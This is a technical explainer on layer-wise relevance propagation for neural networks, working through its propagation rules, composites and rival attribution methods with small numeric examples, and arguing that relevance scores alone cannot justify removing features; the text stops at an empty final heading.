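# Layer-wise relevance propagation: how it explains neural networks, where it fails, and whether its scores can justify removing features

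## What does a relevance score claim about an input?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single predictions of a neural network. It takes the network's output score for one input, such as the "horse" score for a photograph, and divides it backwards through the layers until each part of the input, here each pixel, has a share called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and later researchers adapted it to recurrent networks, graph networks and machine translation. Users mostly view relevance as a heatmap, with one colour for pixels that raised the score and another for pixels that lowered it.

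The definition of LRP guarantees too little about what its scores measure to justify removing features based on such a map, though people who see one often want to. If the bright pixels lie on a photographer's watermark, they may crop the watermark out of the training images to fix the problem. If a column in a table of patients never receives any relevance, they may drop the column, expecting no harm.

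### A network and its output score

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers in which numbers travel in one direction, from the input to the output. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function $g$ to the total:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j).$$

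The most common choice of $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed when an explanation method is applied to the trained network.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. A function called softmax usually converts these numbers into probabilities, but explanations commonly start from the number before that conversion, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) does. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret this score, $f(x)$, as the amount of evidence for or against the class. An attribution method is any procedure that takes the trained network, one input and one class, and returns a score for each pixel, word or table column. These scores describe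 only that one prediction, so a pixel in the same position may get a quite different score in another photograph.

### Relevance as a division of the score

Bach and colleagues set out to write the output as a sum over the inputs,

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d,$$

where $R_d$ is the relevance of input $d$. They assume a classifier whose score is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent. Positive relevance should then mark evidence for the object and negative relevance evidence against it.

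To get there, they require total relevance to stay the same in every layer, from the output down to the pixels. This is called conservation, and Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because whatever flows into a unit from above must flow out to the units below. Each unit must divide all of its relevance among the units below that sent it input, and its relevance must equal the sum of the portions it receives from above. If both conditions hold everywhere, the totals match from layer to layer.

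These conditions do not fix how large each portion should be. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and accept that different algorithms with different results may satisfy them. A formula that fixes the portions is called a propagation rule. The simplest rule divides a unit's relevance among the lower units in proportion to what each contributed to it in the forward pass.

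Bach and colleagues also show that conservation alone does not ensure that relevance scores have the right sign. Take a linear classifier with no bias and two inputs, one of which adds 5 to the score while the other subtracts 3, so that $f(x) = 2$. (These numbers are illustrative; the paper gives the general formula.) Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions gives the first input five eighths of it, or 1.25, and the second three eighths, or 0.75. These relevances add up to 2, as conservation requires, but both are positive, even though the second input lowered the score. In general, this formula gives every input the sign of the prediction. Setting each input's relevance to its own contribution, 5 and −3, also gives a total of 2. Bach and colleagues consider this more plausible for many classification problems, which seems right. Someone who relied on the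 first set of relevances would expect the score to fall slightly when the second input was deleted, but it would rise from 2 to 5.

A correct sum rules out relevance that appears from nowhere, but it doesn't show that the relevance was divided sensibly. Bach and colleagues mention further constraints that would narrow the choice, for instance that a lower unit with a larger weighted activation should not receive a smaller portion, but these still leave the exact values open. In practice, even the sum is often approximate. Under their proportional rule, a unit's bias absorbs or injects some relevance, and the small constant they add to avoid dividing by numbers near zero absorbs a little more.

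### Other ways of scoring inputs

Five other attribution methods serve as LRP's rivals and yardsticks.

- Gradient×Input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, $x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The score is zero wherever the output is locally flat, even if the input did much to bring the output to that level.
- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, starts from a baseline input that stands for absence, such as a black image. It averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled, so that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.
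- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also compares the input with a reference, but does so at every unit in the network. It passes the differences in activation backwards in a single sweep, and its scores likewise add up to the difference in output.
- A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one input gives way to a neutral value, often zero. It needs a fresh run of the network for each input, which makes it slow on images.
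- Shapley values come from game theory and treat the inputs as players who join a team in random order, crediting each with the average change in output on joining. Exact computation has to consider every subset of inputs, so practitioners estimate the values from samples.

The differences disappear on a linear model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and each input's relevance equals its leave-one-out score. More generally, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the scores of a group of inputs add up to the change in output from removing the whole group, for groups of every size, only if the model behaves linearly. The result covers Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT,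 leave-one-out scores and a common form of LRP. These methods give each input a single score, which cannot represent how inputs interact.

Attribution methods can give the same input different scores, all correctly calculated. In a small network from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, even though setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gradient×Input also gives each input zero, because the output is flat at that point. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give each input one half.

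The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of one half when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the first input 0 and the second 1 when the baseline is (1, 0), even though the model and its prediction are the same. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. This applies to LRP as well, where much of the choice lies in the propagation rule.

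### Share, removal and retraining

"How much did this input matter?" can mean several things, and three of them bear on whether to delete something.

One possible meaning of a relevance score is the share of the output score that the input received, which is what LRP reports. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) stresses that LRP explains the output itself and not its local variation. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) likewise says that relevance describes how the output is divided among the inputs, not how it would respond to a change in them. An example from Ancona and colleagues shows that the two can differ even in a linear model. Suppose capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone who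 puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000 dollars, of which the first accounts for 105,000. The next dollar should still go into the second, because it would return 10 dollars there and only 1.05 in the first.

A relevance score could also mean how much the trained model's output changes when we remove the input and keep the weights fixed. Leave-one-out scores measure this change directly, but they require choosing a value to replace the removed input.

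The last is how well a model would do if it had never seen the input. Measuring this requires retraining, and the new model can learn a different way to reach the answer. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) bring 26 explanation methods into one framework in *Explaining by Removing* and distinguish the two kinds of removal. Some methods replace a feature with a neutral value or average over its possible values, while others train separate models without it.

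A trained model can rely on a feature that it wouldn't need if it were retrained. In a hypothetical table that lists people's height in both centimetres and inches, a model might put all its weight on the centimetres, so that column receives all the relevance. Blanking out the centimetres in the trained model ruins its predictions, but deleting them and retraining should barely reduce accuracy, because the inches carry the same information. The inches receive no relevance, but dropping them is safe only if the centimetres stay.

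For this reason, a ranking of inputs by relevance is not enough to decide which inputs to keep. The same is true of methods with firmer mathematical foundations. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the axioms behind Shapley values do not make those values suitable for selecting features. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, meaning a prediction of what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world. That reading requires assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

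### Features, and ways of removing them

So far a feature has meant one input: a pixel, a word, a column. But people often want to remove a concept, such as a watermark or a colour cast. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, counts both raw pixels and attributes such as the colour of a bird's wing as features. LRP scores the pixels, and the user has to work out which concept they belong to. This is easy for a watermark, because it occupies a patch of the image and the user can add up the relevance inside that patch. A colour cast slightly alters every pixel, so the user can't isolate its relevance by location.

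Researchers therefore also look for concepts inside the network. A hidden layer's activations are a list of numbers, so we can treat them as a point in a space with many dimensions. Samek and colleagues describe methods that identify a concept, such as a colour, a material or an object part, with a direction in that space.

Removal, accordingly, can take place at several points:

- Masking at prediction time hides part of the input from a trained model, with a grey patch or an average value in its place. It tests what this model does without the information and leaves both weights and data alone.
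- Editing the training data changes what a model can learn. An engineer may crop out a region, delete a column, add altered images, or rebalance the data so that the feature no longer goes with the label. The edit has no effect until someone trains or fine-tunes a model on the result.
- Suppressing a direction inside the model subtracts the part of the hidden activations that lies along the concept's direction. The images stay as they were, and the layers above receive activations without that component.

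Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare corrections of the last two kinds with another that leaves the feature in the data but changes the training objective, for example by penalising the model for being sensitive to the feature. Evidence that one of these interventions works does not show that the others will. For example, masking a watermark may lower the current model's score, but we can infer little from that about what the next model will learn from cropped images.

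### Spurious features and Clever Hans behaviour

People usually remove a feature because it is spurious, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses photographs of birds as its running example. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model that should tell them from landbirds by their bodies can do well by using the background instead. It then fails on a landbird beside a lake. That correlation exists in nature, but others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

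A model that gets its answers right by relying on such a feature shows Clever Hans behaviour. The name comes from a horse, Hans, who seemed to understand human language and answer questions but was actually reading subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when the questioner's face was out of sight. In the best-known case in the LRP literature, an image classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of the picture to recognise horses. Medical cases are more worrying. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study of speech recordings in which a classifier identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone.

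Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Delzer and Bender point out that the validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, so accuracy stays high until the model runs on data from another source. Networks also tend to rely on features that are easy to learn, and a tag in a fixed corner is easier to learn than the shape of a horse. A relevance map can help because it gives some indication of which parts of the image a correct answer rests on.

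A relevance score cannot establish that a feature is spurious, because that depends on what the model is for. As the survey notes, if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's body the spurious one. The network, the photograph and every relevance score could be the same for either task, but an engineer would have reason to remove the background only if the task were not to classify habitat.

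## How is relevance passed back through a network?

The choice of propagation rule matters, because two rules can produce quite different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### The backward pass

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the software stores the activation of every unit. The user then picks the output score to explain, usually that of the predicted class. The unit that produced it starts with relevance equal to the score, and all other outputs start with zero. The software then works backward through the layers one at a time.

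*Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to implementing LRP, splits the computation for one layer into four steps. The activations, weights and biases are again $x_i$, $w_{ij}$ and $b_j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ in the upper layer already has. The function $\rho$ adjusts the weights and the bias as the rule requires, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that may be zero.

1. Compute the adjusted total of each upper unit: $z_j = \epsilon + \sum_i x_i\,\rho(w_{ij}) + \rho(b_j)$.
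2. Divide the unit's relevance by that total: $s_j = R_j / z_j$.
3. Send the result back along the adjusted weights: $c_i = \sum_j \rho(w_{ij})\, s_j$.
4. Multiply by the lower unit's activation: $R_i = x_i c_i$.

An inactive unit never receives relevance because of step 4. Step 3 has the same form as the gradient calculation in existing software, so an implementation can reuse that code and needs only one backward pass. In their review, Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for covering up patches of the image one by one.

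LRP passes relevance unchanged through activation functions such as ReLU. Bach and colleagues point out that once a unit has its relevance, how LRP divides it among the unit's inputs does not depend on the function $g$ that produced the unit's activation, so $g$ does not need to be differentiable.

### The rules on a small network

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to work through by hand:

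$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

When both inputs are 1, the hidden activations are $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is $y = 3$.

LRP-0 is the simple proportional rule of Bach and colleagues:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j} R_j.$$

The output receives 4 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$, so its relevance of 3 splits into 4 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$. Each input contributes 1 to $h_1$, so each gets half of its relevance, which is 2. For $h_2$, the contributions are 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which add up to 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ gets 2 − 2 = 0 and $x_2$ gets 2 + 1 = 3.

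The zero is correct in a sense, because while both hidden units are active, the network computes $2(x_1 + x_2) - (2x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2$, and $x_1$ cancels out. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner et al., 2019) notes that using LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network gives the same scores as Gradient×Input. In deep networks, LRP-0 therefore also suffers from gradient shattering, in which the gradient changes so abruptly between similar inputs that it resembles white noise.

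LRP-ε adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j.$$

This keeps the denominator away from zero. It also shrinks relevance most where a unit's total is small, which removes noise from weak or contradictory contributions, but some relevance is lost. With a deliberately large ε of 1, the denominators in the small network are 4 at the output, 3 at $h_1$ and 2 at $h_2$. The inputs receive 0.25 and 1.375, a total of 1.625 out of the original 3. As ε grows further, the relevance reaching the inputs approaches zero.

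LRP-γ enlarges the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before dividing:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+} R_j,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1 the positive weights double, and the denominators become 8 − 1 = 7 at the output, 2 + 2 = 4 at $h_1$ and 4 − 1 = 3 at $h_2$. The scores are about 1.14 and 1.86. They still add up to 3, but $x_1$ now has more than a third of the relevance, although a small change in $x_1$ would not move the output at all. The rule is meant to smooth the noise. Samek and colleagues describe it as a gradient that LRP has smoothed and biased towards positive values.

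LRP-αβ separates positive from negative contributions and gives each group its own denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+ + b_j^+} - \beta \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^- + b_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is β = 1 here. Within each group all terms have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the rule needs no stabilising constant. But relevance is conserved only if a unit has both positive and negative contributions. In the small network, $h_1$ has only positive ones. With α = 2 and β = 1 it passes on 12, although its own relevance is 6, and the final scores are 0 and 9. Setting α to 1 for $h_1$ alone would restore the total, but the scores would then be −3 and 6.

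With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP-αβ becomes the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. All relevance then flows through $h_1$, and each input gets 1.5. LRP-γ approaches the same result as γ grows. The z+ rule is robust and has no parameter to tune. However, it cannot show evidence against a class when it starts from a positive score, and it tends to highlight the same pixels whichever class the user asks about.

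| Rule | $R_{h_1}$, $R_{h_2}$ | $h_1$ to $x_1$, $x_2$ | $h_2$ to $x_1$, $x_2$ | Final $x_1$, $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −1 | 2, 2 | −2, 1 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3, −0.75 | 1, 1 | −0.75, 0.375 | 0.25, 1.375 | 1.625 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.43, −0.43 | 1.71, 1.71 | −0.57, 0.14 | 1.14, 1.86 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 6, −3 | 6, 6 | −6, 3 | 0, 9 | 9 |
| z+ rule | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 |

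For the same model and prediction, someone who wanted to drop the lower-scoring input could identify it with LRP-0 but not with the z+ rule.

### Rules for the input layer

LRP-γ and the z+ rule assume that activations are zero or positive. This holds after a ReLU but often not for pixels, which software usually rescales so that some values are negative. For inputs that lie between a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $h_i$, the usual choice is the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule. It divides the relevance of unit $j$ among the inputs in proportion to

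$$q_{ij} = \begin{cases} (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij} & \text{for a positive weight,} \\ (h_i - x_i)\,|w_{ij}| & \text{for a negative weight.} \end{cases}$$

The rule measures each pixel's distance from the extreme value that would lower the unit's total the most, so no share is negative.

Empty background can therefore receive relevance. In Montavon's example with handwritten digits, relevance appears in two horizontal bars beside a "3", where ink would have turned it into an "8". The model uses the emptiness there, but replacing those pixels with the background value, a common way of removing pixels, would change nothing because they already have that value.

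For inputs without bounds there is the $w^2$ rule, which looks only at the weights and divides each unit's relevance in proportion to their squares. In the small network it would give $x_1$ four fifths of the relevance of $h_2$ and $x_2$ one fifth, whatever their values. The flat rule goes further and divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. This produces a smooth, coarse map of the regions that mattered, but it says nothing about which pixels within a region did. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn against using it in fully connected layers, where every unit sees every input and the map would lose all detail.

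### Biases, pooling, normalisation and shortcuts

How much relevance a bias absorbs or injects depends on whether the denominator includes it. If it does, as in Bach and colleagues' version, the inputs under LRP-0 receive the fraction $1 - b_j/z_j$ of the unit's relevance. For example, if a single input contributes 5 and the bias is −3, then $z_j$ is 2 and the input receives 2.5 times the unit's relevance. Kohlbrenner and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs receive exactly the unit's relevance in total.

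Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small patches. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a patch. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest giving that value all the relevance, whereas Montavon's tutorial treats max-pooling as average pooling when passing relevance back. If a patch holds the values 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first approach gives all the relevance to the 5. Under LRP-0, the second gives five eighths to the 5 and one eighth to each 1, even though lowering any of the 1s would not change the max-pooling output.

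Batch normalisation rescales each unit's total using averages from training. These averages are constants in the trained network, so the layer multiplies each total by one number, $s$, and adds another, $t$. Practitioners fold both numbers into the weights and bias of a neighbouring layer before they apply LRP. If that layer comes before the normalisation, its weights become $s\,w_{ij}$ and its bias becomes $s\,b_j + t$. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, note that the folded network gives the same outputs as the original at prediction time.

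The relevance scores can still differ, because the rules depend on how the computation is split into layers. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −5 to a unit, and normalisation then adds 6 to the total of −2, which makes 4. If normalisation is a separate layer, the z+ rule gives no relevance to the −2 because it is negative. All the relevance goes to the constant 6, so none reaches the inputs. After folding, the unit has contributions of 3 and −5 and a bias of 6, so the first input gets a third of the relevance.

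The architecture determines whether normalisation is folded into the preceding or the following layer. Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the documentation of an LRP software package, describes a function that merges normalisation into the preceding layer if no non-linear function separates them. If a ReLU separates them, the normalisation constants have to be folded into the following layer.

A residual connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output $F(x)$, giving $F(x) + x$. This sum acts as a linear layer with two inputs and weights of 1, so LRP-0 divides relevance between the two branches in proportion to their contributions. The relevance passed back along both branches is then added together at the block's input. If the branches contribute 4 and −3, the sum is 1, and they receive 4 and −3 times its relevance. Samek and colleagues found LRP less faithful on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network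 with residual connections, than on VGG-16. They attributed this to VGG-16's standard pooling layers, which suit relevance propagation better than the strided convolutions (filters that skip positions) in ResNet-50.

Multiplication needs a separate convention. Some recurrent networks multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, since the gate acts like a weight. In the comparisons they cite, this worked clearly better on standard networks than splitting the relevance equally or in proportion to the two values. However, the gate then gets no relevance even if closing it would have changed the prediction.

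### Dividing by sums near zero

A unit's total can be tiny even when its contributions are large. If we set the inputs of the small network to $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1.99$, they contribute 2 and −1.99 to $h_2$, for a total of 0.01. Dividing each contribution by this total gives shares of 200 and −199. Bach and colleagues warn that relevance can become unbounded in this way.

Here it does not, because $h_2$ has an activation of only 0.01 and so a relevance of only −0.01. It passes −2 and 1.99 to the two inputs, and their final scores are 0 and 5.97, which add up to the output.

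A bias can remove this protection. If $h_2$ has a bias of 1, its activation rises to 1.01 and its relevance becomes −1.01. If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs still get −2 and 1.99, and the bias gets −1. If the denominator leaves out the bias, it is still 0.01, so $h_2$ sends −202 to $x_1$ and about 201 to $x_2$. The final scores of −200 and about 205 are useless, even though conservation holds exactly for the output of 4.97.

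LRP-0 can be unstable even when no denominator is close to zero. In the original network without biases, raising $x_2$ from 1.99 to 2.01 switches $h_2$ off. The output barely changes, from 5.97 to 6.02, but the scores jump from (0, 5.97) to (2, 4.02). Samek and colleagues note that the number of such breaks in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth. The z+ rule gives scores of about (2, 3.97) before the switch and (2, 4.02) after it. This stability is why people use it in deep networks even though it ignores negative contributions.

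Binder and colleagues show that under LRP-αβ, the positive relevance after $t$ layers is at most $2^{t-1}\alpha^t$ times the starting amount, however large the weights are, whereas their corresponding limit for gradients grows with the weights. For α = 2, the LRP-αβ limit after ten layers is more than 500,000 times the starting amount, so it rules out very little. Under the z+ rule, the total relevance cannot exceed the starting amount.

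Their limit for LRP-γ holds only if γ is larger than the square of the ratio of negative to positive contributions. If the negative contributions to a unit total ten times the positive ones, γ has to exceed 100. In a plain ReLU network, such a unit would usually output zero and have no relevance to pass on, but smoother activation functions such as GELU let some negative values through.

### Composites

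Since each rule has a different weakness, most users now combine several in one network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the typical combination for image classifiers. It uses LRP-ε with a small ε, or LRP-0, for the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-αβ with α = 1 or 2 for the convolutional layers below, and the flat rule or the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule for the input layer.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), also discusses how to choose a rule for each layer. Montavon's tutorial implements the chapter's approach for VGG-16. It uses LRP-0 at the top and LRP-ε in the middle, with ε set to a quarter of the typical size of the totals in each layer. It uses LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in the lower layers and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels.

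LRP-0 and LRP-ε are used near the output because they keep negative contributions, which help to tell one class from another, and because there are few layers there in which noise can build up. Further down, many convolutional layers lie between a unit and the output, and the separate effect of a single pixel is hard to determine. A rule that favours positive contributions is used there because it spreads relevance over whole features, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observed that with LRP-αβ in the upper layers, the scores no longer distinguished the object that belonged to the class from others in the picture. Using LRP-αβ only in the lower layers avoided both this problem and the noise. Samek, Arras and colleagues also justify the choice of rules with Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theory that derives many of them from local linear approximations.

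Most of the evidence that composites work better comes from a localisation test. Kohlbrenner and colleagues took images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects and measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box. They weighted the score by box size, which gave small objects more influence, and a map with the same relevance everywhere scored 1.

On the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, with a fairly shallow network, the four composites scored between 2.5 and 2.7. LRP-0 throughout scored 2.1, LRP-αβ throughout with α = 2 scored 1.8, and the z+ rule throughout scored 1.5. On ImageNet, with VGG-16, the best composite scored 1.90 and LRP-0 scored 1.35, but the best composite's lead over the uniform rules other than LRP-0 was smaller than on Pascal VOC. The results table has two ImageNet rows for LRP-αβ throughout with α = 2, at 1.80 and 1.70, one of which is presumably a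 mislabelled composite. Two composites with α = 1 scored about the same, at 1.70. Without the weighting for size, the best composite put 71.4% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 71.0% for Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method outside the LRP family.

A map scores well on this test if it highlights the object, which is correct only if the model uses the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with average colours, and covering the object lowered the model's score more on average. But a model could still recognise some horses by a watermark, and a map that correctly highlighted the watermark would then lose points. So the composite that scores best on localisation is not necessarily the best one for finding spurious features.

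Different rules have worked best on other tasks. For a network that answers questions about pictures of simple geometric objects, Samek, Arras and colleagues used the z+ rule in every layer of the image-processing part, because an earlier quantitative comparison had found it better than a composite of LRP-αβ and LRP-ε. They report that LRP-ε worked well for a text classifier. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying the z+ rule in every hidden layer. They advise searching over rules and parameters when the user has an objective measure of explanation quality for the task.

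Parameter values don't carry over between architectures either. In the supplement to the conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), Binder and colleagues tested three image networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Faithfulness fell when β was too high or γ too low. For SwinV2-T, a vision transformer, they show a map with γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and one with γ = 1,000 as appropriate. Montavon's γ for the lower layers of VGG-16 was 0.25. A composite copied from one network to another should therefore be tested again before its scores are interpreted.

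### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, try to avoid both the tuning and the small denominators. Their method, R-LRP, multiplies a unit's relevance by each input's contribution and divides by the number of inputs instead of by their total. For a fully connected layer with $N$ inputs per unit, the formula is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_j x_i w_{ij} R_j.$$

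In the small network, with both inputs at 1, $h_1$ gets a relevance of ½ × 4 × 3 = 6 and $h_2$ gets ½ × (−1) × 3 = −1.5. The inputs then get ½ × (6 − 3) = 1.5 and ½ × (6 + 1.5) = 3.75. These add to 5.25, and rescaling them to total 3 gives about 0.86 and 2.14.

Nyiri and Gibaru say that R-LRP satisfies conservation up to a multiplicative factor. This guarantee is weak, because any non-zero total equals a non-zero score multiplied by some factor. The individual units do not conserve relevance, and the factor differs between them. In the example, $h_1$ passes on all of its 6, but $h_2$ passes on only −0.75 of its −1.5. Without the division, units with larger totals gain influence at every layer, so R-LRP makes the scores more stable but also changes what they mean.

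In Nyiri and Gibaru's experiments, the scores identified useful pixels. For a classifier of cats and dogs, they kept the 15% of input values with the highest scores in each picture and set the rest to zero. The classifier was still right 81% of the time with R-LRP's selection, compared with 62% for the best of the other LRP rules. R-LRP also did best on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, LRP-αβ was the only remaining alternative. LRP-γ gave poor maps, as did LRP-ε with ε above 1, and smaller values of ε produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

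R-LRP was compared only with single rules, so we don't know whether it would beat a well-chosen composite. Residual connections also reintroduce division. The two branches return relevance on different scales, and adding them directly caused visible artefacts in the maps. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each branch by a ratio of sums, whose denominator can again be close to zero.

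## What theory stands behind the rules?

Bach and colleagues chose their propagation rules largely by judgement. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes that choice as mainly heuristic and tries to derive rules from the function the network computes. If the derivation holds, users have a reason to trust a relevance map besides how plausible it looks.

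### Expanding around a root point

A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. Montavon and colleagues pick a point $\tilde{x}$ where the output is zero, which they call a root point. To first order, the output is then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Each term belongs to one input and can serve as that input's relevance. In their illustration, a network detects a building in a photograph, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting the blurred image from the original leaves only the building, and the slopes give the detector's sensitivity to each pixel.

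Taylor expansion works badly on a whole deep network. Finding the nearest root takes a slow search that may fail, and the root may differ from the image only by a tiny, meaningless perturbation. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. It treats the unit's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, finds a root of that function, and passes the terms of the expansion down as relevance.

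Montavon and colleagues call a relevance map consistent if its scores add up to the model's output and none are negative. They acknowledge that this is a weak requirement. Spreading the output evenly over all pixels satisfies it, and so does assigning all of it to the first pixel. Ruling out negative scores also assumes that no pixel counts as evidence against the class in the model.

### Deriving the z+ rule

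Take a hidden unit $j$ whose relevance equals its activation, as happens when the output simply adds up the hidden units. Its inputs are zero or positive and its bias is zero or negative:

$$R_j = \max\left(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\right).$$

1. While the unit is active, its slope with respect to input $i$ is $w_{ij}$, so that input's share is $w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$.
2. To find a root, shrink every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction $t$ and leave the others alone. At $t = 1$ only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so the total must reach zero somewhere along the way.
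3. Shrinking lowers the total by $t\sum_i x_i w_{ij}^+$, which means that it reaches zero at $t = R_j / \sum_i x_i w_{ij}^+$.
4. Inputs with negative weights have not moved and get nothing. Each of the others gets $w_{ij}\,t\,x_i$, which is

$$\frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j.$$

Adding up what input $i$ receives from all units gives the z+ rule. Searching in another direction leads to another root and another rule. The unit $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ from the small network above has an activation of 1 when both inputs are 1. If its relevance is also 1, four rules correspond to these roots:

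| Rule | Root point | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1/3, 2/3) | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| $w^2$ rule | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| z+ rule | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |

All four points make $2x_1 - x_2$ zero, and all four pairs of shares sum to 1. The $w^2$ rule uses the nearest root, (0.6, 1.2), which is not a possible image if no pixel can exceed 1. Montavon and colleagues therefore choose the search direction based on the values the inputs can take, so the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule for pixels searches towards a corner of the permitted range.

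### From one layer to many

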